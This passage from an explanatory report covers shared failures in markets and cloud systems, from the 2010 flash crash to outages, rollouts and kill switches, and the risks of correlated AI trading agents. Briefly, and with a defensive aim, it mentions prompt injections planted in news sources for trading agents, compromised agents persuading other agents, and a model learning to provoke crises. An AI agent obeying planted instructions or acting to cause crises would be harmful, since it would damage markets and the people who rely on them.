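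The exchange disputed the official account, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading (CME Group, 2010). It said the fund company made less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. It called the order a legitimate hedge, entered in small pieces, and blamed the mood of the market. CME also argued that its own market was more stable, reporting that the price range of the futures within a single minute was at times only a fifth of SPY's.

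CME had an obvious interest in showing that its market had worked, and its percentages are less reassuring than they look because much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The order was small relative to total trading but more than ten times what the intermediaries were prepared to hold. Still, the 5% figure makes it unlikely that the fund company alone caused the last plunge. More probably, its order had helped to use up the buyers, so that modest sales by others were enough to make prices plunge.

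In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. American authorities accused him of *spoofing*, placing large orders to give a false impression of supply or demand, then cancelling them before anyone can accept them. He pleaded guilty in 2016. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). On the day of the crash, his false sell orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini.

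It is unclear whether Sarao's orders caused the crash. He admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, but he did so as part of a settlement. The timing also fits poorly with the prosecution's account, because he cancelled the main batch of orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) rebuilt the order book to the thousandth of a second and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders were the cause. The orders sat well away from the current price, and on the days they studied, imbalances that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They couldn't rule out that some firms' algorithms had reacted to such orders anyway, since nobody outside those firms knows which signals the algorithms used.

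A judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in January 2020, after prosecutors praised his help with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Aldrich and colleagues found the data consistent with the official explanation, a nervous market plus a large and clumsy sale. They also found that some trades in SPY reached the public price feed later and later as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the prices, and returned when they could tell old prices from new. Or the feed may have fallen behind because trading was so fast. Aldrich and colleagues called this finding preliminary. If it is right, the crash was partly a failure of a shared data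 feed, and the five-second pause may have contributed less to the recovery than is usually thought.

### August 2007: the same shares in many funds

In the second week of August 2007, a group of *quantitative* hedge funds, which used computer models to pick shares, began losing money. They bought the shares that their models rated as cheap and *sold short* those rated as expensive, which means they sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Such a fund should be safe from a general fall in the market, because its gains on the shares it sold short offset its losses on the shares it owns.

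Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggested that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded cash. A fund that closes its positions sells the shares it owns, which pushes their prices down, and buys back the shares it borrowed and sold, which pushes their prices up. Every other fund with similar positions then loses money on both sets of shares.

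Borrowing makes this much worse. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own money holds $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short, so its positions are eight times its capital. Then the shares it owns fall by 1% and the ones it sold short rise by 1%. The fund loses $8 million and has $92 million left. If its lender limits positions to eight times capital, it can now hold only $736 million, so it has to close $64 million of positions. Those trades push prices further in the same direction, and the next fund has to close positions too.

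The losses came mainly on 7, 8 and 9 August, and on the 10th prices moved much of the way back. Khandani and Lo took this as a sign that hurried selling had caused the losses, because they would not have expected prices to return if the models had simply stopped working.

In a later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated funds that followed five common ways of rating shares, and found signs of trouble from July until the end of the year. They located two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and the other running from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which lost heavily in the week of 6 August but made money before and after it. This suggests that market makers withdrew from the market starting on 8 August, when the funds needed buyers.

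Khandani and Lo inferred this from prices, without the funds' own records, and presented the forced sale as a hypothesis. It is persuasive because no single piece of bad news explains why funds with different owners and different software lost on the same days and then partly recovered together. The funds had never agreed to act together, but their models had picked many of the same shares, probably because they had learned from much the same market history. No manager could see how many other funds held those shares.

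### April 2013: one false message

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 143 points, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). It was roughly back to normal by 1:13, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Syrian Electronic Army hacks AP; DOW briefly tumbles*. Newsday reported that the companies in the S&P 500 had briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

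The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's president, claimed responsibility.

This was an attack, whereas most of the evidence on shared failures comes from outages and accidents. The attackers needed control of only one source that many traders relied on at the same time, not access to any exchange or trading firm. It isn't clear how much of the fall algorithms caused. Some traders blamed automatic trading, and the speed of the fall is consistent with that, but people can also sell within a minute.

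DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the hoax message never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so a program that waited for the wire before trading would have lost a little time but avoided the mistake. Firms have reason not to wait, because whoever sells first on true news gets the best price. The agency denied the message from another account within minutes, which ended the fall as quickly as it had begun. A false message about something slower to check, such as a bank's losses, might have done more damage.

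### What circuit breakers have achieved

American exchanges have had a *market-wide circuit breaker* since the year after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6% in a day. The current version stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, stops it again at 13%, and ends trading for the day at 20%. In 2010 the first threshold was 10%, and the flash crash stopped just short of it, so the circuit breaker was not triggered. Only the exchange in Chicago halted its market automatically, for five seconds.

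Regulators soon added a circuit breaker for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Under that rule, Accenture's shares would have stopped falling near $36 instead of reaching one cent. In 2013, regulators replaced it with a rule that bars trades too far above or below the average price of the past five minutes. The limit is usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

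The new rule's hardest test came on Monday, 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had fallen more than 8% overnight, and American shares opened sharply lower. The SEC later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 funds and shares that day, an average of nearly three each. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which, like SPY, hold a basket of shares.

A fund of this kind normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because arbitrageurs buy it when it gets too cheap. To do that safely, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them. That morning, some of the shares were halted or hadn't opened yet, so the arbitrageurs held back, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The breaker halted the funds too, and a fund that reopened without enough buyers could fall and stop again. A rule that halts each share separately can therefore remove information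 that traders need elsewhere. The exchanges later agreed on a more gradual way to reopen after a halt.

The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The exchanges reviewed these halts in the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group Regarding the March* (2021) and concluded that the rule had worked as intended and calmed the market. They were judging their own rule, with advice from large trading and investment firms. On three of the four days, shares closed below the level at which trading had stopped, which makes the calming effect hard to demonstrate, since nobody knows how those days would have gone without the halts. The lower closes don't prove that the halts failed either, because there was real bad news and a pause can't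 change what companies are worth.

China had a worse experience with the breaker it introduced in January 2016, which paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market closed early on the first day, and three days later it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. A breaker can cause the rush it is meant to prevent when its thresholds are this close together, because investors have good reason to sell quickly after the first pause, before the second threshold locks them in.

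Trading pauses seem to work best when prices have fallen because buyers are briefly missing, as in May 2010, or because of a rumour that traders need time to check. Pauses would probably have done little in August 2007, when the damage came from moderate moves in many shares over several days. A fund could run out of money without any single price moving far enough to trigger a pause.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

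The algorithms in these episodes followed fairly narrow rules. Some investors now use language models to read news, compare companies or decide what to buy, so it matters whether agents built on the same model all trade the same way.

Economists call it *herding* when traders ignore their own information and copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models herd, using the same kind of task that earlier researchers had given human traders in the laboratory. Each trader gets a private hint about what a share is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

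A simplified version shows why copying is usually a mistake. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $0 or $100, and each trader gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. The first trader gets a good hint and buys, which raises the price from $50 to $70. If the second trader gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out and the share is worth $50 on average, so the second trader should sell at $70 rather than copy the first. Copying pays only if the price adjusts too slowly. If the price were still $50 after two traders with good hints had bought, a third with a bad hint should also buy, because two good hints and one bad one make the share worth $70 on average.

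Hansen and Lee found that the models made rational choices more often than people had, though the models also showed some human biases. They mostly relied on their own hints and gave less weight to what others were doing, so advice from AI might lead to fewer bubbles. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd in situations where herding was profitable. Such herding is sensible for each trader but can still move prices together.

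This result is reassuring about copying, but not about traders who reach the same conclusion separately, because each trader in the experiment had its own private hint. In a real market, thousands of agents may read the same company announcement, and if they run on the same model, they may all misread it in the same way without observing each other. That would be a common-cause failure rather than herding. Using different models may not be enough to prevent it, since separately built models often make the same mistakes.

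Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) simulates a stock market with a working order book, in which language models trade in different roles set by their written instructions. Some looked for cheap shares, some followed price trends and some acted as market makers. The models stuck to their roles, and the simulated market had bubbles and reacted slowly to news, as real markets do. Lopez-Lira warns that similar instructions could produce correlated trading and make markets less stable. But two firms that rent the same model can trade quite differently if they give it different instructions.

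Some simple arithmetic shows how much a small similarity matters in a large market. Suppose N agents each buy or sell one share, with equal chances. The typical gap between purchases and sales, as a fraction of all their trades, is then:

Typical imbalance = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. If they decide independently, ρ is 0, and the imbalance is 10% with 100 agents and 1% with 10,000. Most orders find a partner, and the market makers have little left to absorb. With a correlation of only 0.1, the imbalance is 33% with 100 agents and still 32% with 10,000. The second term shrinks as more agents join, but the first doesn't, so a bigger crowd no longer makes the market steadier. The 0.1 is invented, and the experiments don't say what the figure would be for real trading agents.

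Language models usually take seconds or longer to answer, far too slow to have competed with the high-frequency traders of 2010. For now, they are more likely to affect which shares a fund holds than how it trades them within a second. If so, August 2007 is a better guide to the danger than May 2010, because it unfolded over days and involved funds that had chosen similar shares, an overlap that stayed hidden until someone had to sell.

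Attackers who took over a news source today could also go further than the 2013 hackers by planting a prompt injection for the trading agents that read it.

### The warnings from regulators

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that wide use of the same AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more alike and so deepen a crisis. It also warned about dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and models that are hard to check. In October 2025 it reported on how regulators could monitor AI use, and found that most were still at an early stage and short of data.

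In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using AI could take increasingly similar positions and all sell at once when markets come under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without anyone intending it.

Neither body had measured how alike AI traders are. Their warnings rest on the history of older algorithms and on reasoning about shared suppliers. That is a fair reason to collect better data, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely an AI-driven crash is.

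### A model of AI agents and financial stability

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) express this reasoning mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, and Lee is the economist who tested herding with Hansen. The paper is preliminary and gives their own views, not the Federal Reserve's.

They start from the way banks estimate losses on loans. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults, the share of the loan it would then lose, and the size of the loan. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee replace these as follows:

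Expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

An agent's blast radius is how much its actions can affect. For example, if an agent controls $500 million and has a 0.1% chance each day of making a serious trading mistake that loses 2% of that money, the expected loss is $10,000 a day.

As with the hundred services that depend on one component, we can't tell from this average whether many firms' agents would fail separately or together. Nagaraj and Lee show that if all the agents rely on one foundation model, worst-case losses can't fall below a certain level, however many agents there are. The first term in the formula for trading imbalances behaves the same way.

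Agents that respond to each other can make the floor worse in two ways. First, if each agent gives weight to what the others do, a small shared error grows as it passes between them, and it grows more if agents defer to each other more in a crisis. Hansen and Lee's experiment gives some reason to hope that such deference is weak, at least when prices adjust properly. Second, a compromised agent may persuade others to act badly. Cutting the technical links between firms' systems isn't enough to prevent this, because the persuasion can reach them another way.

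Nagaraj and Lee also model deliberate attacks, where the floor rises with the number of agents if the attacker's gain also rises but the cost of the attack doesn't. Each firm spends too little on prevention because other firms get part of the benefit, as with the hospitals that all choose the same operating system.

They conclude that monitoring and detection can't remove the floor, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single foundation model beforehand. The history of markets doesn't support a conclusion this strong. The central result is about irreversible harm, and it assumes that nobody can review an irreversible action in time to stop it. That assumption almost directly implies that only prevention works.

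Much of the harm in a market crash can be at least partly reversed. In May 2010, prices recovered after a five-second trading pause, and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades. The losses of August 2007 were harder to undo, because a fund that had sold its shares at the bottom didn't own them when prices recovered. How far the model applies to finance therefore depends on how much of the damage from AI trading would be hard to undo. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and say that fitting the model to real data is the main problem they leave unsolved.

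## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Several defences limit the damage when many systems fail together, but each adds expense or delay, and most create a new weakness. A second supplier protects against failures with a common cause but adds another place where a company's data can leak. Barriers between systems slow contagion, but they can also keep engineers from making repairs.

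Nearly all the measured evidence on these defences comes from ordinary cloud software. Some of it should carry over to AI, because an AI service with overloaded servers fails much like any other service. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of trouble in services that run language models. Evidence from ordinary outages is less useful for understanding prompt injection, or cases where several models give the same wrong answer.

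### Three suppliers instead of one

Using several suppliers is a defence against common causes. Suppose a company uses three independent suppliers, each with a 5% chance of a breach in a given year:

Chance of a breach at all three = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

Chance of a breach at one or more = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

Suppose a company uses three suppliers, any one of which can keep its service running. If a breach knocks a supplier out, the service fails only when all three are down, so the risk of an outage is 400 times lower than with one supplier. But if the company gives all three the same secret, such as its customers' medical records, a breach at any of them exposes it, and the risk of exposure is nearly three times as high as with one supplier.

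Suppliers can also share a cause, such as a common cloud company or software library. In the beta-factor model, β is the fraction of each supplier's breaches that come from a shared cause:

| β | Breach at all three | Breach at one or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

At a β of 10%, losing all three suppliers is about 40 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently, but still only a tenth as likely as losing a single supplier. Correlation makes a leak somewhat less likely, but only because the same number of breaches is clustered into fewer incidents.

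A company can avoid part of the leak problem by dividing its customers among the suppliers. Each customer still faces a 5% risk, but one breach exposes only a third of them. The company can also split a secret into three pieces, one for each supplier, so that any two recover it. A thief then has to break into two suppliers, and the chance of that is about 0.7%. The company can also lose one supplier without losing the secret. This works for backups and keys, but not for most of what a company sends to a language model, because the model has to read the text to answer it.

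Changing AI suppliers in the middle of a task is also hard because the second model has no record of the conversation. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested a gateway that forwards the whole conversation to the backup model. Across 750 switches, the backup's answers reflected the earlier conversation 99.2% of the time, according to an AI judge, compared with almost never when the gateway forwarded nothing. But forwarding gives the second supplier everything the customer told the first, so a breach at either one can expose it.

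An early version of this gateway had a worse problem, which was that it kept all conversations in one shared store and sent the backup model fragments of the wrong ones. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports that switching worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but the success rate fell to about 28% with 100. Every request still came back marked as successful, so ordinary monitoring would have shown nothing wrong. This happened in a test system, but a company with the same design could buy a backup for reliability and mix up its customers' data. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which sells gateways, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

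### Diversity in practice: Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that thousands of computers keep jointly. It is a good test of supplier diversity because separate teams write the programs, called clients, that those computers run. When a bug crippled a client called Prysm, the share of the network taking part fell to 75%. Ethereum needs two-thirds to make transactions final, so it kept working. In *Mainnet postmortems*, Offchain Labs credits client diversity with preventing any noticeable effect on users. The company develops Prysm and so has reason to play down the harm, but the arithmetic supports its claim, since the same bug could have stopped transactions from becoming final if Prysm had run more than a third of the network.

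Client diversity depends on how many clients exist and how evenly users are spread across them. *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (2024) found that the distribution of Ethereum's users across clients was heavily skewed. It also cites a 2020 bug in one client that led to 30 blocks of transactions being wrongly accepted and a loss of about $8.6 million.

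Different programs can also disagree. If one Ethereum client crashes, the others keep running, but if it calculates a different result, the network can split into two groups with different records. *Dissimilar Redundancy in DeFi* (2022) explains this risk and notes that maintaining several clients is expensive, though it judges the diversity to have been very beneficial over Ethereum's first six years. A firm that runs two AI models in parallel has a similar problem when one approves a payment and the other rejects it. A majority vote among three models can still be wrong if two share a mistake.

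### Variety without a second supplier

Automatic software diversity is much cheaper because everyone keeps the same product and a computer makes each copy different. One form is memory-layout randomisation, which Microsoft built into Windows Vista. It helps against both common causes and contagion.

Suppose each machine randomly uses one of 256 memory layouts, and a worm works on only one of them. If the worm attacked a million machines, it would take over about 3,900 and probably crash many of the rest. If each infected machine would otherwise infect 100 others, it now infects about 0.4 on average, so the outbreak dies out. Randomising layouts protects secrets better than uptime, because a crashed machine leaks nothing but also does no work. The defence fails if another flaw reveals the layout.

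Some tools go further and reorder a program's functions and variables in each copy. Others run two differently arranged copies side by side and stop if the copies behave differently, which uses more computing power. Engineers also have a harder time comparing crash reports when each customer's program is slightly different.

All of this comes from ordinary software. The nearest equivalent for AI-written code is to ask one model for several versions, but those versions share many mistakes.

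Variety also arises by accident when a company is partway through replacing old software. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 affected only customers who were on the older of its two main traffic programs and had a certain set of security rules. Cloudflare (2025) reports that these customers accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. The newer program, written in the language Rust, didn't have the bug. But newer code can fail too, and the November outage also involved a Rust program.

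### Barriers and limited permissions

Compartmentalisation mainly interrupts contagion by removing links along which a compromise could spread. It can also contain a common cause if each compartment has its own copy of the faulty part.

Amazon divides its cloud into regions. When its DynamoDB database service failed in northern Virginia in October 2025, customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies. But the regions weren't fully separate. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, couldn't run queries with one common type of login anywhere in the world, because a defect made Redshift look up those users in northern Virginia, according to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

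Google's regions would have contained a fire or a power cut, but they gave less protection in June 2025 because they shared settings. Each region ran its own copy of the program that checks whether a request is allowed, but all the copies used settings that Google replicates around the world within seconds. A single change with blank fields crashed the program everywhere, according to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

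Limited permissions reduce what an intruder gains from a successful attack. A travel company's agent needs to change the bookings of the customer it is serving, but it doesn't need to read everyone's records or send messages to the payroll agent. If its permissions match those needs, following a planted instruction can harm only that customer. Limiting how many agents each agent can write to also lowers the reproduction number, which is the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. If each agent can write to only one other, an attack that works on half the agents that read it will die out.

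The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 illustrates the same point in ordinary software, because the compromised security scanner could read publishing passwords it did not need.

Tight permissions can delay repairs. In both of Cloudflare's late-2025 outages, its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). Only a handful of employees had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Some customers also couldn't log in during the November outage because the login page relied on Cloudflare's own bot check, which was down. The company has since built backup ways into 18 key services, according to its follow-up, *Code Orange*. Each backup is another entrance it has to guard against intruders.

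### Staged updates and urgent fixes

A company that updates in stages sends the new version to a few machines, watches them, and then sends it to more. This stops a shared cause of failure before it reaches every machine. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update would probably have crashed only the first group of machines if the company had released it in stages.

The first group of computers to receive an update has to be large enough for a fault to appear. If an update crashes only the one in 1,000 computers that have a particular setting, a first group of 500 has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

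Releasing a change gradually doesn't reveal a fault if nothing triggers it during the release. After adding a feature to its request checker on 29 May 2025, Google released the new version region by region. Nothing went wrong, because the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy, which someone added on 12 June. Google's report says that a flag for turning on the feature gradually would have exposed the fault in testing. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions this claim because the fault stayed hidden in real use for two weeks. The flag would have helped only if it had led someone to test the faulty part. Google's plan to send settings to its regions gradually is more convincing, because the bad policy would then have crashed one region first.

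Staging conflicts with urgent security fixes, since customers who get the fix last stay exposed while the first group tries it. Before the December outage, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually releasing such a fix for a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. During the release they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. They caused the outage when they turned that tool off through another system, which reaches every server within seconds.

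In this case the conflict was smaller than it looks. The change took about a minute to reach the whole network, and Cloudflare declared an incident two minutes later. If the engineers had turned the tool off on 1% of servers and waited five minutes, they would probably have seen the errors, and five minutes is a small delay even during an attack. The choice is harder when a fault takes hours to appear and attackers are already breaking in.

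Cloudflare now releases most changes to its settings gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. It thinks this work would have prevented both outages, but it is judging its own repairs, and the follow-up doesn't include failure counts from before and after the work. Releasing changes gradually hasn't made the company slow. In one week, it started more than 50 releases of the system that runs its customers' programs. Customers on the free plan get each version first, so they carry most of the risk of a bad one.

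Staging works only if someone can tell that something has gone wrong in the first group. A crashed computer is obvious, but a decline in a model's ability to read contracts is harder to notice because the model still answers promptly. Complaints that a model has got worse are common, but when Pandey and Singh looked for reports specific enough to trace to a cause, they found none. For groups of AI agents, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to possible harm. This guidance is reasonable, but they report no measured results for it.

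### Load limits and the rush to retry

An outage can last long after the original fault is fixed, because programs whose requests failed try again and these retries keep the service overloaded. Engineers call this self-sustaining cascade a *metastable failure*, and load limits interrupt it.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show how retries can keep a server overloaded after a surge in requests has ended. The server can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. If a brief surge leaves more than 140 requests in the queue, new requests wait more than four steps, so clients send each of them at least twice. The server then receives 60 or more requests per step, the queue grows, and clients retry even more. Much of the server's capacity then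 goes to repeats of requests it has already answered.

One remedy is *exponential backoff*, in which a client waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Engineers usually add a random delay so that clients don't all retry at once. Another remedy is for the server to answer original requests before retries, which it always has the capacity to do because only 30 original requests arrive per step. Either change can remove the failure in the model, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer the second because it doesn't make clients wait longer.

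These failures are rare but do a lot of damage. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by employees of a very large cloud company, reports that standard protections handle the vast majority of faults in the public cloud, but not this kind. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 cases at 11 organisations. Such failures caused at least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the cases, and many lasted between four and ten hours. In over 55% of the cases, engineers cut the load directly, for example by turning requests away. The reports often lacked detail, so Huang and colleagues had to judge which incidents to count.

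Two outages in 2025 followed the pattern. Amazon restored DynamoDB's missing addresses at 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages its rented computers then collapsed under its backlog. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. After trying several other fixes, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted some of the machines, and by 5:28 the system had reconnected every computer. At Google, copies of the request checker all called on the same database at once as they restarted, because nobody had given them random delays. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Customers were affected from just before 11 a.m. until after 6 p.m., according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

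AI agents can cause the same rush. Pandey and Singh ran 100 simulated agents against a mock model provider that briefly returned an error. The agents all retried at the same fixed interval and hit the provider's limit together each time, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Retries also cost more with language models, because a provider may charge for an answer that breaks off halfway.

Load limits turn away real customers. Amazon began relaxing its limits at 11:23 a.m. and finished at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after it had repaired the addresses. A faulty limit can also cause an outage by itself. LiteLLM, the gateway library, can count the requests in progress and refuse new ones above a maximum. In one bug that Pandey and Singh describe, the counter for a customer's key went up when a request started but didn't always come down when the model provider failed. After enough failures,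 the gateway refused every request on that key, although none were in progress.

Spare capacity also protects against overload, but it is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. A company that accepted only 300 requests a second would avoid this risk but leave most of its equipment unused on an ordinary day.

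### Falling back on something simpler

A fallback leaves the shared fault in place but lets work continue without the failed part. It can be as simple as keeping the last settings that worked, as Cloudflare's software now does when it receives a file it can't read. If there is no previous file, some of its checks *fail open*, letting traffic through, while others *fail closed* and block it. Failing open makes sense for a filter against unwanted bots, because letting bots in for an hour is better than losing the website for that long. It would be a poor choice for a check on who may withdraw money, because an attacker could bypass the check by crashing it.

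Automatic fallback can make an outage worse. While Amazon was recovering from its outage, a system that checks whether machines are healthy began testing new ones before their network connections were ready. It marked them as faulty and, as the errors mounted, switched traffic away from whole groups of machines, including healthy ones. Engineers turned off the automatic switching at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped. Redundancy had also helped cause the outage. Amazon ran three independent copies of its address-updating program in separate groups of data centres, and the outage began when two of them worked on the same record at the same time.

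People are the most flexible fallback, but companies adopt AI partly to employ fewer of them. Suppose an insurer once had 50 clerks who each processed 20 claims a day, and now has AI agents and ten clerks. In an outage, the ten can process 200 of the day's 1,000 claims, or 100 if they are out of practice and work at half speed. Having fewer clerks reduces capacity by 800 claims and lost skill reduces it by another 100, so the insurer's most useful preparation might be deciding which claims can't wait. Lost skill matters more where a slow or clumsy response is dangerous, as in running a power grid. Pendleton and colleagues point out that an AI failure at a bank might mean a needless fraud alert, while one at a utility could cut off electricity or water.

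Rehearsals show whether a fallback works. On 7 April 2026 more than 200 Cloudflare employees practised using the emergency access routes. Amazon is adding tests of the recovery process for which it had no procedure. A useful drill has to disable everything that would be unavailable in a real outage. In the June outage, Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page was down too, and some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it also ran on Google's cloud. Drills take working time, and a realistic one can cause an outage if the fallback fails.

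The evidence for rehearsal is weaker than that for load limits. Most of it is companies describing what they have started doing, and all of it comes from ordinary software.

### The off switch is also a target

A central shutdown control can stop a common-cause failure or an outbreak much faster than a repair. Google had built one into its new request checker. Engineers found the cause of the June outage within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had used the control to turn off the faulty part everywhere. Writing and releasing a fix would almost certainly have taken longer.

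Cloudflare's December outage came from a similar control, a kill switch for disabling security rules that cause problems. Its engineers had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used it on the type of rule they were disabling. Doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The switch acted on the whole network within seconds, so the bug took effect just as widely and quickly.

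Because these controls reach every agent, they also attract attackers. Someone who takes over a switch that stops every agent can use it without finding a flaw in any of them, just as someone who controls a carmaker's server may not need to break into the cars. An attacker who wanted harmful agents to keep running could disable the switch instead.

A rough calculation shows when a shutdown switch is worth having. Suppose a fleet-wide fault has a 1% chance of happening each year, and lasts ten hours without the switch but one hour with it. The switch then saves an average of 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 hours a year. If a wrongful shutdown also lasts ten hours, the switch does more harm than good once the yearly chance of one exceeds 0.09 / 10 = 0.9%. If the switch needs only one key, and that key has a 5% chance of being stolen, it might not be worth the risk. If it needs any two of three independently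 stored keys, the chance that a thief gets enough of them is about 0.7%. Keeping all three in the same password store would bring the risk back to that of a single theft. Requiring two people also slows the response in an emergency, when one of them may be asleep.

Operators can also limit how much one command can stop. After the October outage, Amazon announced a limit on how much capacity its automatic health checks could remove at once. A similar limit on a shutdown switch for AI agents would let staff stop one group, check the result and continue. Working in stages would slow the response to a fast outbreak, so the right limit depends on how quickly the harm spreads. The agents also need to restart in groups, or they may overload the infrastructure they share, as Google's programs did when they restarted after its switch had worked.

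## Who can find shared weaknesses, and who must act on them?

No company can find most shared weaknesses by itself, and each has too little reason to fix the ones it does find. Insurers and regulators can compare many companies, so they are better placed to do both. So far, insurers have mostly refused to cover the risk, and the rules for identifying shared suppliers apply mainly to finance.

### Why protection is worth less next to an exposed partner

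*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) explains why firms that can pass harm to each other spend too little on protection. In its main example, an airline that scans all its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that didn't scan it. Kunreuther and Heal found a similar problem in computer networks, and two firms whose AI agents exchange messages could have it too.

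In their numerical example, each of two firms has a 20% chance of a breach that starts at home. An unprotected partner adds a 10% chance of a breach that arrives from outside. A breach costs $1,000, and a second one does no further damage. Protection costs $185 and stops every breach that starts at home, but none that arrive from the partner. Each firm's expected cost is then:

| | Partner protected | Partner unprotected |
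|---|---|---|
| Firm buys protection | $185 | $285 |
| Firm does not | $200 | $280 |

Buying protection saves a firm $15 if its partner is protected, but costs it an extra $5 if its partner is not. Two protected firms will therefore stay protected, and two unprotected firms will stay unprotected, even though each unprotected firm would pay $95 less if both bought protection.

Protection is worth $200 to a firm with a protected partner but only $180 to one with an exposed partner, because a breach would sometimes have come through the partner anyway. In a computer network, one infected machine can reach all the others, so the value of protection drops quickly as the network grows. With the same numbers, it is worth about $77 to a firm with nine unprotected partners and about $1 to a firm with 49.

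Firms also ignore the harm they pass on to others. If protection cost $250, neither firm would buy it to avoid an expected loss of $200 from attacks that start in its own systems. Yet both would be better off if both bought it, since each would pay $250 instead of facing an expected loss of $280 from attacks that start at either firm.

A firm's protection is worth less when its partner is unprotected only if a second breach adds no damage and protection can't stop breaches that come through the partner. These assumptions won't always fit AI. If every breach leaks different data, each one adds damage, and protection keeps its full value whatever the partner does. Protection may also stop breaches that come through a partner, as a vaccine stops infections caught from other people. Kunreuther and Heal point out that people have more reason to get vaccinated when others haven't. The same is true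 of a firm whose agents check every message from a partner, but most agents trust messages from other agents in the same system. In either case, a firm still has no reason to count the harm it does to others.

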